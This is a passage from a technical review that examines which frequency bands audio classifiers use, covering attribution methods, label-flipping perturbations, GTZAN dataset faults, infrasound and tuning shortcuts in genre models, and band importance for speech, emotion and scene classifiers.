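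Another experiment mixed the sufficient signals from many clips of one genre. On average over the 50 pairs of model and genre, a mixture could include about 84% of the signals and keep the label. Three models still labelled a mixture of all 99 classical signals as classical, but for Whisper no mixture of disco signals worked. The developers say the mixtures don't sound like any particular genre, which suggests the models don't need recognisable music. However, 99 complete classical recordings played at once wouldn't sound much like classical music either, and without that comparison it's hard to tell how much of the strangeness comes from the sufficient signals rather than the mixing.

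### Flipping a label with one frequency

After finding a sufficient set, the developers altered the amplitudes of its components until the model's label changed. They allowed up to 1,000 changes per clip, about 0.4% of the components in a music excerpt. They report that changing one frequency out of 240,000 flips the classification 58% of the time, but the results for individual models show a lower rate for the genre task.

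| Task | Model | Flipped within 1,000 changes | Share of those flips that took one change | Share of all attempts that one change flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genre | First DistilHuBERT | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| Genre | Second DistilHuBERT | 78% | 48% | 37% |
| Genre | Wav2Vec2 | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| Genre | Whisper | 82% | 25% | 21% |
| Genre | AST | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| Emotion | Wav2Vec2 | 99% | 79% | 78% |
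| Emotion | DistilHuBERT | 75% | 35% | 26% |
| Emotion | Whisper | 99% | 9% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The 58% figure matches only the most easily flipped genre model, and it is a share of successful attempts, not all attempts. We can infer this from the Wav2Vec2 genre model, whose published figure for flips that took at most five changes is 69%. That can't be a share of all attempts, because only 55% of them succeeded. Averaged over the five genre models, one change flipped about 27% of the clips that the models had originally classified correctly.

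That is still a lot, though the developers report that the change can be practically inaudible. Changing only a few components doesn't guarantee this, since a single component can be as loud as a whistle. They also changed single frequencies in a short-time transform, which confines the change to a moment instead of spreading it over the whole clip. On clips they had already flipped, this worked at least 91% of the time with windows of 256 samples (16 ms). In one case, a small spike 1.6 seconds into a recording changed the label from "calm" to "sad".

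Many of the altered signals no longer flip the decision once they are saved as an ordinary WAV file, which stores each sample as an integer. A 16-bit file has 65,536 levels, and rounding to the nearest one can change a sample by more than the alteration did. The flip is more reliable when the altered samples go straight into the model as a floating-point array. An attacker with that kind of access could exploit it, but often not by uploading a standard audio file.

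A flip is also limited evidence that a model relies on a particular band. If a clip lies close to the boundary between two labels, small changes in many different directions may flip its label. The component the search changed may therefore not be one the model relies on for other recordings.

### Do other models accept the same frequencies?

In the January experiments, the responsibility scores of the five genre models peaked at broadly similar frequencies. If the models use the same evidence, a set of frequencies that is sufficient for one should often be sufficient for another. In April, Kelly and Chockler tested this with 13 models. They ran each model on the reduced signals found for the others in its task and counted how often the label stayed the same.

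Each range below runs from the model whose sets the other models accepted least often to the model whose sets they accepted most often. The last column assumes that a guessing model picks each label equally often.

| Task | Models | Sufficient sets accepted | Complete sets accepted (April sense) | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music genre (GTZAN) | 5 | 20–29% | 37–49% | 10% |
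| Spoken emotion (RAVDESS) | 5 | 11–25% | 17–36% | 14% |
| Real or fake speech (ASVspoof 2019) | 3 | 30–83% | 71–81% | 50% |
| Real or fake speech (In the Wild) | 3 | 36–55% | 33–61% | 50% |

For music, the average for sufficient sets was about 26%. Kelly and Chockler argue that models that had accurately learned musical cues would agree far more often. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search trims each set until it is barely enough for one model to keep its label. A second model that uses the same cue but needs slightly more of it would assign a different label.

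They also suggest that the higher rates for fake speech might point to genuine evidence, at least in some of the detectors. But that task has only two labels, so two models that share nothing would still agree about half the time. On the In the Wild collection, which the detectors weren't trained on, the rates for sufficient sets are close to chance. All three detectors also accept near silence as real speech, so a default answer may explain some of the agreement and some of the disagreement.

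The detectors' sufficient sets keep nearly all the intelligible speech, whereas a handful of tones was enough for classical music. A speech recogniser produced almost the same transcript from the reduced signals as from the originals, with a similarity of 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1.

Some models with ordinary accuracy were outliers. When Kelly and Chockler combined the sufficient signals for "fake" and applied the result to real recordings from ASVspoof 2019, two detectors changed their label to "fake" 53% and 50% of the time, and the third never did. All three are fine-tuned versions of Wav2Vec2. In the other tasks too, a set of frequencies sufficient for one model did not seem more likely to work on another model because they shared a pretrained network.

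### Attribution maps and spoken digits

An attribution map divides the model's score for one recording among all the parts of the input, instead of looking for a subset that would be enough. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does this by working backwards through the network. It starts with the score for a class and passes it from each layer to the one before:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

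Here R_j is the relevance of unit j in one layer, and z_ij is how much unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 6, 3 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the map accounts for the whole score. Unlike FreqReX, LRP requires access to the network's weights.

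*AudioMNIST* (2018) applied LRP to networks that identified either the digit or the speaker's sex in 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits. For sex, the maps suggested that the spectrogram network used the voice's fundamental frequency and its harmonics. To test this, the experimenters rescaled the frequency axis so that male voices had the harmonic spacing of female voices and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network usually gave the opposite answer, as expected if it relies on pitch. However, rescaling also moves the resonances of the vocal tract, so pitch may not be the only cue.

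For the network that identified digits from waveforms, accuracy fell from 92.53% to 92% when a random 1% of the waveform samples were set to zero, to 85% when the 1% with the largest amplitude were, and to 77% when the 1% that LRP ranked highest were. LRP's ranking therefore picked out samples that mattered more to the network than the loudest ones. But the ranking doesn't show which frequencies matter, because every frequency contributes to every sample.

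Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, solved this by adding an inverse Fourier transform in front of the network. This extra layer turns frequency components into the waveform that the network expects, so it changes nothing about the prediction. LRP can then go back one step further:

R_k = r_k · Σ_n cos(2πkn/N − φ_k) · R_n / x_n

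R_n is the relevance of sample x_n, and r_k and φ_k are the amplitude and phase of frequency k. The AudioMNIST clips are one second long, so these frequencies are 1 Hz apart.

They used this method to compare a network trained on waveforms with one trained on spectra. For female voices, the most relevant frequencies in the waveform network were 182–255 Hz and 392–487 Hz, which correspond to the fundamental and the next harmonic. The spectrum network focused on 157–253 Hz and 18–20 Hz. The latter band is far below any speaking voice and is probably noise, but this network was still more accurate, at 98% against 92% for the waveform network.

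A planted shortcut gave a clearer test because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Vielhaben and colleagues added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the spoken zeros and trained a new digit network. Its accuracy was about 94%, the same as a network trained on clean data, but it labelled 98% of noisy clips "zero" whatever the digit. In one example, its relevance was concentrated between 0 and 50 Hz, while the clean network's relevance was concentrated on the voice.

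Relevance maps from different methods can disagree about the same network. In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) estimate relevance without using the network's weights. They apply thousands of random masks, each removing a set of frequencies, then average the masks in proportion to the model's score for the class under each one. For one female speaker, their map mostly marked the fundamental, whereas the LRP map also marked the harmonics.

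Researchers usually compare such maps with a deletion test, in which they remove the highest-ranked frequencies first and measure how quickly the score for the correct class falls. A lower area under that curve is better. For digits, Brüsch and colleagues obtained 0.119 with FreqRISE and 0.128 with LRP. For sex, the values were 0.226 and 0.235, so the test hardly settles whether the harmonics matter. The test may also favour FreqRISE, because both set frequencies to zero. García-Peguinho and colleagues warn about this kind of circularity. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) applies another check, removing whole bands, to maps for machine sounds.

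Artificial signals avoid the problem because the experimenter knows which frequencies determine the label. Brüsch and colleagues built signals from 10 to 50 sine waves and trained networks to detect combinations of four particular frequencies. With little noise in the training data, FreqRISE and LRP both found at least 99% of the relevant frequencies. With more noise, FreqRISE found all of them but LRP found only 63.8%, even though the networks were 100% accurate at both noise levels.

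## Do music genre classifiers use sound that people cannot hear?

At least one family of genre classifiers, support vector machines (SVMs), used some sound below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing. This was found on one dataset, GTZAN, which also supplied the music for the FreqReX experiments. There is much less evidence about neural networks, although one genre network from 2019 depended on the exact frequency to which the musicians had tuned, which listeners also normally ignore.

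### GTZAN and its faults

GTZAN contains 100 half-minute music excerpts for each of ten genres. George Tzanetakis and Perry Cook used it for an early genre classifier in 2002, and it became the most popular public dataset for the task. It came without artist names or titles. In *The GTZAN dataset*, Sturm (2013) listened to every excerpt and identified about 92% of them. Among 100 earlier studies that used the dataset, he found only five outside his own recent work in which anyone seemed to have listened to even part of it.

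GTZAN contains 50 exact repetitions and 21 more cases of excerpts from the same recording. "Lady Marmalade" appears four times in the pop category. All 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae is by Bob Marley. Sturm counted 93 excerpts as mislabelled, based on the tags that last.fm listeners had given the songs and artists. A few recordings have static or clipping, and the last 25 seconds of one reggae clip are useless. Sturm estimated that a perfect classifier would score about 94.5%, so a higher score would suggest a problem. That estimate may be too high, since *Machine learning for music genre* (2019), a review, cites a comparison in which music experts agreed with GTZAN's labels only 59.1% of the time on average.

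The faults inflate some scores much more than others. Sturm tested five classifiers on random splits of the data and on splits that kept all of an artist's excerpts on the same side. Separating the artists lowered accuracy by 7 points for the least affected classifier and 25 points for the most affected one. The most affected classifier used scattering features, the kind that later turned out to pick up inaudible sound. It clearly beat the least affected one on random splits, but there was no significant difference between them when the artists were separated.

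Researchers still use GTZAN. *Comparison of spectrogram scaling in multi-label Music Genre Recognition* (2025) describes it as a staple of the field despite its problems. A classifier trained on it for *Latent Fourier Transform* (2026) reached 81.8% on validation data.

### What scattering features measure

In 2014 Joakim Andén and Stéphane Mallat reported GTZAN accuracies between 80.9% and 91.4% for SVMs, most of which used features from the scattering transform. This transform passes the signal through layers of filters, somewhat like a convolutional network, but its designers fix the filters in advance. The first layer splits the sound into bands, takes the magnitude of each and averages it over time:

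S₁(t, λ) = |x ∗ ψ_λ| ∗ φ(t)

Here x is the signal, ψ_λ is a filter centred on frequency λ, φ is the averaging window and ∗ means filtering. The result is much like a spectrogram with 85 rows. The second layer filters the fluctuating magnitude of each band again before averaging it:

S₂(t, λ, μ) = ||x ∗ ψ_λ| ∗ ψ_μ| ∗ φ(t)

This measures how strongly band λ pulses at modulation frequency μ. The pulsing 200 Hz tone described earlier would give a large value at λ = 200 Hz and μ = 20 Hz.

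The SVM receives the logarithms of these values. It compares a new feature vector f with stored training examples v_j and weights each example by e^(−γ‖f − v_j‖²), where γ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Every feature contributes to that distance, so it is hard to tell from the trained SVM which ones influenced its classifications.

Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues (2016) first examined the classifier's filters and found that 12 of the 85 in the first layer are centred below 20 Hz. This showed that inaudible sound could reach the classifier, but it didn't show that the sound predicted genre or that the classifier used it.

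### From available to used

The researchers then changed one part of the experiment at a time, starting with how they split the recordings between training and testing. The random split put 75% of each genre into training and the rest into testing. For the fault-filtered split, they removed 70 repeated or distorted recordings and assigned 640 others to training and 290 to testing, with no artist in both sets. Every system scored at least 15 points lower on the fault-filtered split than on the random one.

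Next they replaced the SVM with a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time (for example, whether feature 85 is above a certain value). They trained a separate tree on each first-layer feature. The two splits differed most clearly for features from bands close to or below the lower limit of hearing. They also trained a tree on only the 12 features from below 20 Hz, where people cannot hear. It scored 60.40% on the random split, where guessing gives 10%. That is close to the accuracy Tzanetakis and Cook originally reported for GTZAN.

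The 2016 paper reports a score of 22.47% for this tree on the fault-filtered split, but Rodríguez-Algarra's doctoral thesis, *A Critical Look at the Music Classification Experiment Pipeline* (2020), reports 39.37% for what appears to be the same test. A score of 22% would mean that the infrasound does little more than identify particular artists and recordings, while 39% would mean that a good part of the cue also works for artists who were not in the training data.

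Finally, the researchers filtered the test recordings to weaken everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 dB. They couldn't hear any difference, but the SVMs, trained on unfiltered audio, did much worse. The table gives mean recall, which is the share of each genre's clips labelled correctly, averaged over genres.

| Features | Random split, original audio | Random split, filtered | Fault-filtered split, original audio | Fault-filtered split, filtered |
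| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mel spectrogram | 78.0% | 39.2% | 53.3% | 30.1% |
| First-layer scattering | 79.2% | 31.6% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| First and second layers | 88.0% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Time-frequency scattering | 87.2% | 62.4% | 68.5% | 55.1% |
| Adaptive time-frequency scattering | 85.6% | 64.8% | 68.6% | 44.5% |
| First to third layers | 83.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 53.2% |

For first-layer features on the random split, the error rate rose from 20.8% to 68.4%. All the scores stayed above 10%, so the classifiers also used other evidence.

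The filter is a fifth-order Butterworth. By the formula given earlier, a single pass weakens a 20 Hz tone by 30 dB only if the half-power point is near 40 Hz, in which case it also weakens a 30 Hz tone by about 13 dB. Some of the 2016 drop may therefore come from losing very deep but audible bass.

### Reliance or mismatch?

The SVMs might also have failed because the filtered audio was unfamiliar. Rodríguez-Algarra's thesis has the right control for this, because he also trained SVMs on filtered recordings. These are the scores on the random split:

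| Features | Trained and tested on original audio | Trained on original, tested on filtered | Trained on filtered, tested on original | Trained and tested on filtered audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-layer scattering | 79.2% | 31.6% | 30.4% | 73.6% |
| First and second layers | 88.0% | 50.8% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Time-frequency scattering | 87.2% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 86.0% |

Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount whether infrasound was removed from only the test audio or only the training audio. When it was removed from both, accuracy fell by less than 6 points. So the large drops in the 2016 table do not measure how much the infrasound contributed to accuracy.

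Rodríguez-Algarra explains this by noting that the filter weakens each band by the same amount in every recording, which preserves the differences between recordings. A 30 dB cut subtracts about 3.5 from each affected logarithmic feature, and an SVM trained on the shifted values can still use them. That may be right, but the SVMs trained on filtered audio may instead have relied on audible sound, and the mismatched ones may have failed because a shift in 12 features moved every test clip away from all the training examples. Under the distance formula above, this would happen even if the 12 features had nothing to do with genre. Deleting those features and retraining would show how much the SVMs depended on them.

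The follow-up study's decision trees provide better evidence of reliance, because shifting a feature can't affect a tree that doesn't use it. Filtering the test audio reduced mean recall by an average of 61.5% for trees trained on most kinds of scattering features, so these trees must have been using the lowest bands.

### Paired tests on 3,840 classifiers

A comparison between a random split and a fault-filtered one changes the training data as well as the test data. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (2019), gave each trained classifier several test sets that differed only in the suspected cue:

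1. Draw 100 training clips per genre at random with replacement, so that some clips appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Use the clips left out as the test set. Check that at least ten per genre are by artists absent from the training set, and if not, hold out some artists and draw again.
3. Make a second test set by deleting every clip whose artist appears in training.
4. Make filtered copies of both test sets. The new filter weakens sound at 19 Hz and below by 60 dB but leaves 20 Hz almost untouched, so it takes out very little audible bass.
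5. Repeat 40 times, with 12 feature sets and 8 learning methods, for a total of 3,840 classifiers.

They then related the score with the cue under control, y′, to the ordinary score y with a straight line:

y′ = α · y + κ

If α is close to 1 and κ is clearly negative, the cue adds about the same number of points to every classifier's score. If κ is close to 0 and α is below 1, the cue multiplies scores instead. For repeated artists, α was 0.712 and κ was 0.034, and the line fitted well. A classifier that scores 80% on the ordinary test would be expected to score about 60% on unfamiliar artists, while one that scores 10% by guessing would stay at about 10%. The average loss was 8.5 points, but the loss for blues, which has nine artists, was 19 points.

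The average loss from removing the infrasound was slightly larger, at 9.8 points, but its size depended on the features. Scattering features lost between 41% and 57% of their mean recall, while no other feature set lost more than 4%. The others included mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, whose filters are all centred within the range of hearing.

The infrasound also changed which method looked best. The ranking of methods on the ordinary test closely matched the ranking on the test without familiar artists (Kendall's τ = 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings), but it matched the ranking on the filtered test much less closely (τ = 0.52). With features from the first two scattering layers, naive Bayes, a simple method, went from the worst of the working methods to the best when the infrasound was removed.

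Only one of the eight learning methods was a neural network, a small multi-layer perceptron that the researchers deliberately left untuned. It scored close to chance whatever they did to the audio, so the study doesn't show whether a neural network that classifies genres well would use the infrasound.

### Where might the infrasound come from?

GTZAN has content below 20 Hz that predicts its genre labels, but the physical source of that content is unknown. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues argue that it is not the very deep kick drums of hip-hop, because filtering reduced recall by only 5.5% for hip-hop, compared with 37.2% for jazz. This comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because recall for hip-hop would also stay high if the classifiers labeled filtered clips as hip-hop by default. The drop for jazz is stronger evidence against a musical source, since the lowest note of a standard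 double bass is about 41 Hz.

That leaves the recording process. GTZAN's creators deliberately included recordings of varied fidelity, and Rodríguez-Algarra suggests that recordings by the same artist probably have similar infrasonic patterns. Plausible sources include turntable rumble, ventilation noise and a constant offset added by a cheap converter. (These are guesses, though the trees relied heavily on the two features nearest to 0 Hz, where an offset would show up.)

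Some evidence supports the link with artists. Filtering lowered recall by 28 points even on the clips that the classifiers had trained on, which suggests that they partly recognised individual recordings by their infrasound. In the 2019 study, removing familiar artists and infrasound together lowered scores for scattering features by less than the sum of the separate losses, which the researchers take as a sign that the cues overlap. But the same result would occur without overlap if each change reduced scores by a fixed proportion. Suppose a classifier scores 60%, new artists reduce any score by 30% and filtering halves it. The separate losses are 18 and 30 points, which add up to 48, but the two changes together leave a score of 21%, a loss of 39 points.

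### A network that depends on tuning

The clearest result for a neural network concerns pitch. Most Western instruments tune to an A of 440 Hz, and the other notes are spaced in semitones, each about 5.9% higher in frequency than the last. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification* (2019), Qin and Lerch adapted a song-tagging convolutional recurrent network to two genre datasets, GTZAN and FMA-small (8,000 clips in eight genres). They then shifted the pitch of the test clips up or down by as much as five semitones, in steps of about a fifth of a semitone, without changing the tempo.

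Accuracy was highest with no pitch shift, at about 88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on FMA-small. It tended to fall as the shift grew, as expected, since large shifts distort the sound of instruments. But it also dipped at half a semitone, recovered at a whole one, dipped again at one and a half, and so on. Distortion from the pitch-shifting software can't easily explain this pattern, because a whole-semitone shift should cause more distortion than a half-semitone shift. The obvious difference is that whole-semitone shifts put the notes back on the usual pitch grid.

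The network's input had just enough frequency resolution to show this. Its 96 mel bands went up to 6 kHz and were about 27 Hz apart near 440 Hz, where a semitone is 26 Hz.

The effect was strong for pop, slight for rock and absent for jazz. Qin and Lerch think this is because synthesizers default to 440 Hz, whereas acoustic players' tuning varies, so the network was trained on more varied tuning in acoustic genres. When they added pitch-shifted clips to the training data, including shifts by fractions of a semitone, the effect disappeared. They warn that the usual practice of shifting clips only by whole semitones might not help, which makes sense because the notes still land on the same set of pitches.

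This shows that the network depended on tuning, but it may not have used tuning as a clue to genre. It may have handled off-grid notes poorly because it was trained on so few of them. If it did treat exact 440 Hz tuning as a sign of synthesizers, the tuning would be weak but real evidence about the music, as tempo is for dances.

### What carries over to pretrained models

Whether a current model can use infrasound depends first on its input. A 25 ms spectrogram window covers only a quarter of a cycle at 10 Hz, so the spectrogram can't separate 12 bands below 20 Hz as the scattering filters do, though strong rumble might still raise the values in its lowest rows. Longer windows can resolve these low frequencies better. The mel spectrogram in the 2016 study had 740 ms frames, and the SVM that used it lost almost 39 points when the infrasound was removed.

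Other preprocessing may weaken the lowest frequencies without removing the cue. The classifiers in *Music Genre Classification Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) use pre-emphasis, which subtracts a fraction α of the previous sample from each sample:

y(t) = x(t) − α · x(t − 1)

Pre-emphasis with a typical α of 0.97 makes a 10 Hz tone about 30 dB quieter at GTZAN's sampling rate of 22,050 Hz. But it filters every training and test recording in the same way, so a classifier could still learn from the differences that remain between them.

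Models that take the raw waveform have no such limit on their input, though training may do little to make them retain sound below 20 Hz. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) found that waveform models were more sensitive than others to the removal of low bands when detecting generated music, which is a different task from genre classification. According to *When Do Pretrained Audio Representations Help Music Recommendation?* (2026), the music model MERT learns by predicting hidden stretches of audio, partly as represented by a transform whose bands are spaced like musical notes. CLAP, another widely used model, learns to match recordings with written descriptions, which seldom mention rumble or tuning.

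For this reason, a model like MERT seems more likely to still depend on tuning than on infrasound. *CLaMP 3* (2025) reports that MERT detects key and classifies pitch better than models trained to match audio with text, and both tasks need fine spectral detail. This evidence is indirect, since a model can represent pitch precisely without using it to label genre. *Beyond Genre* (2025) tested MERT and three other current models for bias, but not by frequency band. Filtering a test set at 20 Hz or shifting its pitch by half a semitone would be an easy check on any of these four models.

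## Which bands do speech and environmental-sound classifiers use?

The bands a classifier uses depend on the task, and often on the class. One emotion classifier stopped recognising sadness when filtering removed frequencies below 500 Hz. Classifiers of everyday sounds did best on low bands for some classes and on high bands for others. Of these tasks, only speech recognition has a detailed human benchmark, because researchers have measured since the 1940s how much each band helps people understand speech.

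### Emotion in speech

Van Gisteren tested a wav2vec 2.0 classifier whose accuracy fell from about 93% to 74.45% in the telephone band. A classifier could have a similar overall accuracy even if it got every clip of one emotion wrong. Sad clips make up about a quarter of his four-emotion test set, so a classifier that misclassified all of them but did as well as before on the rest would still score about 70%.

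Van Gisteren therefore drew a separate heat map for each pair of emotions. For sad against neutral, each point shows the number of sad clips labelled sad, divided by the number labelled either sad or neutral. The recordings came from IEMOCAP, about 12 hours of dialogue by ten actors. He describes these trends as the filter removed more of the low end:

| True emotion | Effect of removing low frequencies |
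| --- | --- |
| Sad | Labelled neutral nearly every time once everything below 500 Hz is gone. Also confused with happy beyond about 1 kHz and with angry beyond about 2 kHz |
| Angry | Often labelled happy or neutral, especially beyond 2 kHz, but seldom sad before that point |
| Happy | Labelled neutral to some degree in almost every range, except some that keep the whole low end |
| Neutral | Mostly stable until the lowest 2 kHz is gone |

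When the top of the spectrum was removed instead, leaving 50 Hz to 5 kHz, the classifier did not mistake sad speech for neutral. This makes it less likely that the earlier errors on sad speech occurred only because filtered speech was unfamiliar to the classifier.

The pairwise measure can give a high value for one pair of emotions even when the classifier recognizes few clips of the emotion being tested. If it labels 10 of 100 sad clips sad, 90 neutral and none angry, its sad-neutral value is 10%, but its sad-angry value is 100%. The results for neutral may also be stable because "neutral" is the classifier's default answer.

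The same trends appeared on MELD, a collection of clips from the television series *Friends*, except that removing roughly the lowest 1 kHz seemed to reduce confusion between neutral and angry speech. But the classifier's accuracy on unfiltered MELD was only 48.98%. By the thesis's counts, about 57% of the clips across the four emotions are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have scored higher. The MELD results are therefore weak support for any pattern found on IEMOCAP.

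Relying on the lowest frequencies to recognize emotion isn't obviously a shortcut, because they include the voice's fundamental frequency, whose rise and fall is one of the main cues to emotion. *Sound frequency affects speech emotion perception*, a study of people with impaired pitch perception, used a low-pass filter at 500 Hz because it makes the words unintelligible but preserves most of the melody of speech. On the telephone, people can still infer a missing fundamental from the spacing of the harmonics above 300 Hz, but a classifier trained only on full-range speech may never have learned to do that.

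High frequencies might also matter for recognizing emotion. According to the review *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026), researchers have associated high-frequency cues with emotional arousal (how agitated or calm a speaker is). A classifier could therefore need high frequencies for one emotion and low frequencies for another.

### Recognising words, by machine and by ear

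For human listeners, a band-importance function gives the share that each frequency band contributes to understanding speech. The American standard ANSI S3.5-1997 uses such a function to calculate a speech intelligibility index:

SII = Σ I_i · A_i

I_i is the importance of band i, and A_i is the fraction of the speech in that band that the listener can hear. The importances add up to 1. As *Frequency-Weighted Training Losses for Phoneme-Level DNN-based Speech Enhancement* (2025) explains, the standard lists them for eighteen third-octave bands, and they come from intelligibility studies. In these studies, listeners usually hear speech through low-pass and high-pass filters with different cutoffs, and the experimenters calculate how much each extra band improves recognition.

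In the standard's table, the most important band, centred at 2 kHz, has a weight of about 0.09. The bands centred between 315 and 3,150 Hz, close to the telephone band, have a combined weight of about 0.78, which is enough for people to follow nearly all of a sentence with the help of context. The bands centred at 400 Hz and below have a combined weight of only about 0.11, so the region that made such a difference to the emotion classifier contributes little to understanding the words.

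Adding up the separate contributions of frequency bands only approximates their combined effect. Two narrow bands far apart may each let listeners recognise fewer than 20% of words, yet together allow more than 80%. The opposite happens when two bands carry the same evidence, because their combined effect is then smaller than the sum. Single-band tests on a neural network could similarly miss how much two bands contribute together.

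A fair comparison between people and machines would give both the same filtered speech. The closest published test is *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Weerts, Rosen and colleagues, 2021), which ran several leading recognisers through standard listening experiments and compared the results with those of people. Some systems resembled the listeners on some tests, but all differed from people in how they used spectral invariance (broadly, coping with changes to the spectrum), the fine timing of the waveform and the periodicity of the voice. The more accurate, more recent systems tended to match people better.

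Those systems are now old. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) compared people with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on sentences in noise. A University of Zurich news release, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, reports that current systems sometimes do better than people in noise. Neither comparison varied the frequency band. A recogniser could match human accuracy in noise and still weight the bands quite differently from people.

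*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested current speech recognisers, but not people, on filtered speech. The low-pass cutoffs ranged from 4 kHz down to 500 Hz, and the high-pass cutoffs from 500 Hz up to 3 kHz. The main results combine these filters with resampling and with amplification by a factor of 10 to 40. The score is the increase in word error rate, adjusted for how badly each change harms the estimated sound quality. The large Whisper model scored 12.7 and the base model 88.8, although their error rates on clean speech were close, at 8.0% and 9.6%.

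This shows that performance on clean speech is a poor guide to robustness, but we can't tell from the combined score which band either model needs. Resampling to an eighth of the original rate acts as a severe low-pass filter, because speech sampled at 16 kHz keeps nothing above 1 kHz. Extreme amplification can cause a different problem by clipping the waveform.

*Dompteur* (2021) describes a speech recogniser, built with the open-source toolkit Kaldi, that was retrained on audio without anything below the threshold of human hearing. Its word error rate rose only from 5.90% to 6.50%, so speech recognition evidently needs very little of the inaudible sound that mattered so much for genre. This doesn't show whether the original recogniser used any inaudible sound, because the model was retrained. Restricting speech to progressively narrower bands raised the error rate gradually.

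A recogniser may need even less for a particular word. In bubble analysis, experimenters cover speech with noise, leave small random holes in the noise and record which holes allow correct recognition. *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition* (2020) reports that a recogniser identified the word "actually" when the holes covered only 400 to 3,200 Hz, although the clean word had little energy at the frequencies they revealed. The recogniser may have used this low energy as a clue, or guessed a common word from very little evidence. Longer words generally required more of the speech.

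### Scenes and sound events

Acoustic scene classifiers identify where a recording was made, such as in an airport or a park. In *SubSpectralNet* (2018), Phaye, Benetos and Wang trained separate classifiers on three overlapping parts of the spectrogram. They trained on 6,122 ten-second clips of ten kinds of scene from the DCASE 2018 challenge and tested on another 2,518.

Each of the three partial classifiers received 20 of the 40 mel bands. The recordings were sampled at 48 kHz, so the low part ends at about 3 kHz, the middle part covers roughly 1 to 8 kHz, and the high part starts near 3 kHz. A fourth classifier combined what the other three had learned. It reached 72.18% accuracy, compared with 65.66% for the challenge's baseline network, which processed the whole spectrogram at once. Size doesn't explain the gain, because a baseline enlarged to have more parameters than the new network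 reached only 66.79%.

The low part of the spectrum worked best for airports, and the middle part did relatively well for buses. For public squares and trams, one of the partial classifiers beat the combined one. Phaye and colleagues suggest that the rest of the spectrum may add misleading outliers in these scenes. Alternatively, a partial classifier may simply label too many clips "tram".

They had earlier tried a much simpler method. For each of 200 mel bands, they averaged the level over time and assigned a clip to the scene with the nearest average. For buses, this method classified fewer clips correctly in the middle bands, yet the network trained on the middle part did relatively well. A band's average level is a poor guide to its usefulness because a network can also use changes over time and combinations of bands.

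The more useful band also differs between individual sound events. *Offload Rethinking by Cloud Assistance for Efficient Environmental Sound Recognition on LPWANs* (2025) compares classifying sounds from only their high bands and from only their low bands, at the same spectrogram resolution. The clips came from ESC-10 and UrbanSound8K, two collections of everyday sounds. High bands worked better for helicopters, waves and drilling, and low bands worked better for some other classes.

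A sound's strongest band isn't necessarily the one that distinguishes it, which may explain the helicopter result even though the thump of the rotor is low. *Masked Conditional Neural Networks for Environmental Sound Classification* (2018) found that a network confused four UrbanSound8K classes with one another, and attributes this to the low tones they share. Adding train and road-traffic recordings produced more confusions of the same kind. If many machines hum at similar frequencies, a classifier has to separate them by something else, plausibly the high bands.

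*Sub-Spectrogram Segmentation for Environmental Sound Classification* (2019) divides the spectrogram into four frequency bands, classifies each separately, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. Accuracy was highest when the low frequencies were divided more finely and the low bands generally had larger weights. The high band contributed little by itself, but the system still needed it.

A different kind of test leaves every band in place and alters the balance between them. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, multiplied each row of a mel spectrogram by its own constant:

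x′(n, t) = h(n) · x(n, t), with each h(n) between 1 − ε and 1 + ε

With ε = 0.1, no row becomes more than 10% stronger or weaker. The classifier's gradients were then used to search for constants that would make it fail. Accuracy fell even at small values of ε for two pretrained networks, PaSST and CNN14, on everyday sounds (ESC-50), spoken commands (SpeechCommands) and instrument notes (NSynth). ESC-50 was the most vulnerable. On ESC-50 and SpeechCommands, random constants within the same limits reduced accuracy significantly less, so the larger drop came from particular combinations of constants.

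The search adjusts all 64 or 128 rows together, so a failure doesn't show which band caused it. Averaging the constants for each class might show, for example, whether the network fails to recognize dog barks whenever one region becomes quieter, but Dettmer and colleagues report only overall accuracy curves.

### The source or its surroundings?

None of these tests show whether a useful band contains the labeled sound or something that accompanies it. For example, high-frequency content in a helicopter clip might come from the engine, wind on the microphone or file compression.

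Background is harder to separate from signal in acoustic scenes. Ventilation rumble is background in a recording of a dog, but it is arguably part of what an airport sounds like. A hum from one recorder is not part of the airport, even if every airport clip contains it. The rumble and the hum could occupy the same low band, and Phaye and colleagues' low-band classifier would score well with either.

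One way to tell whether a band belongs to the source or to the recording conditions is to record the same source with different equipment, or mix a clean recording of it into several backgrounds, and then repeat the band test. A band that belongs to the source should stay useful when the equipment or background changes. Clips that contain only the background, like the silent stretches in the Alzheimer's recordings, provide a second check.

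### What learned filters can show

Before such tests were common, researchers often looked at the filters a network had learned. In *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (2017), Lee, Park and colleagues trained the same type of network on music, spoken commands and scene sounds, all resampled to 16 kHz. To see what a filter responded to, they started with 729 samples of random noise (about 46 ms), repeatedly changed them to strengthen the filter's response, and plotted the spectrum of the result.

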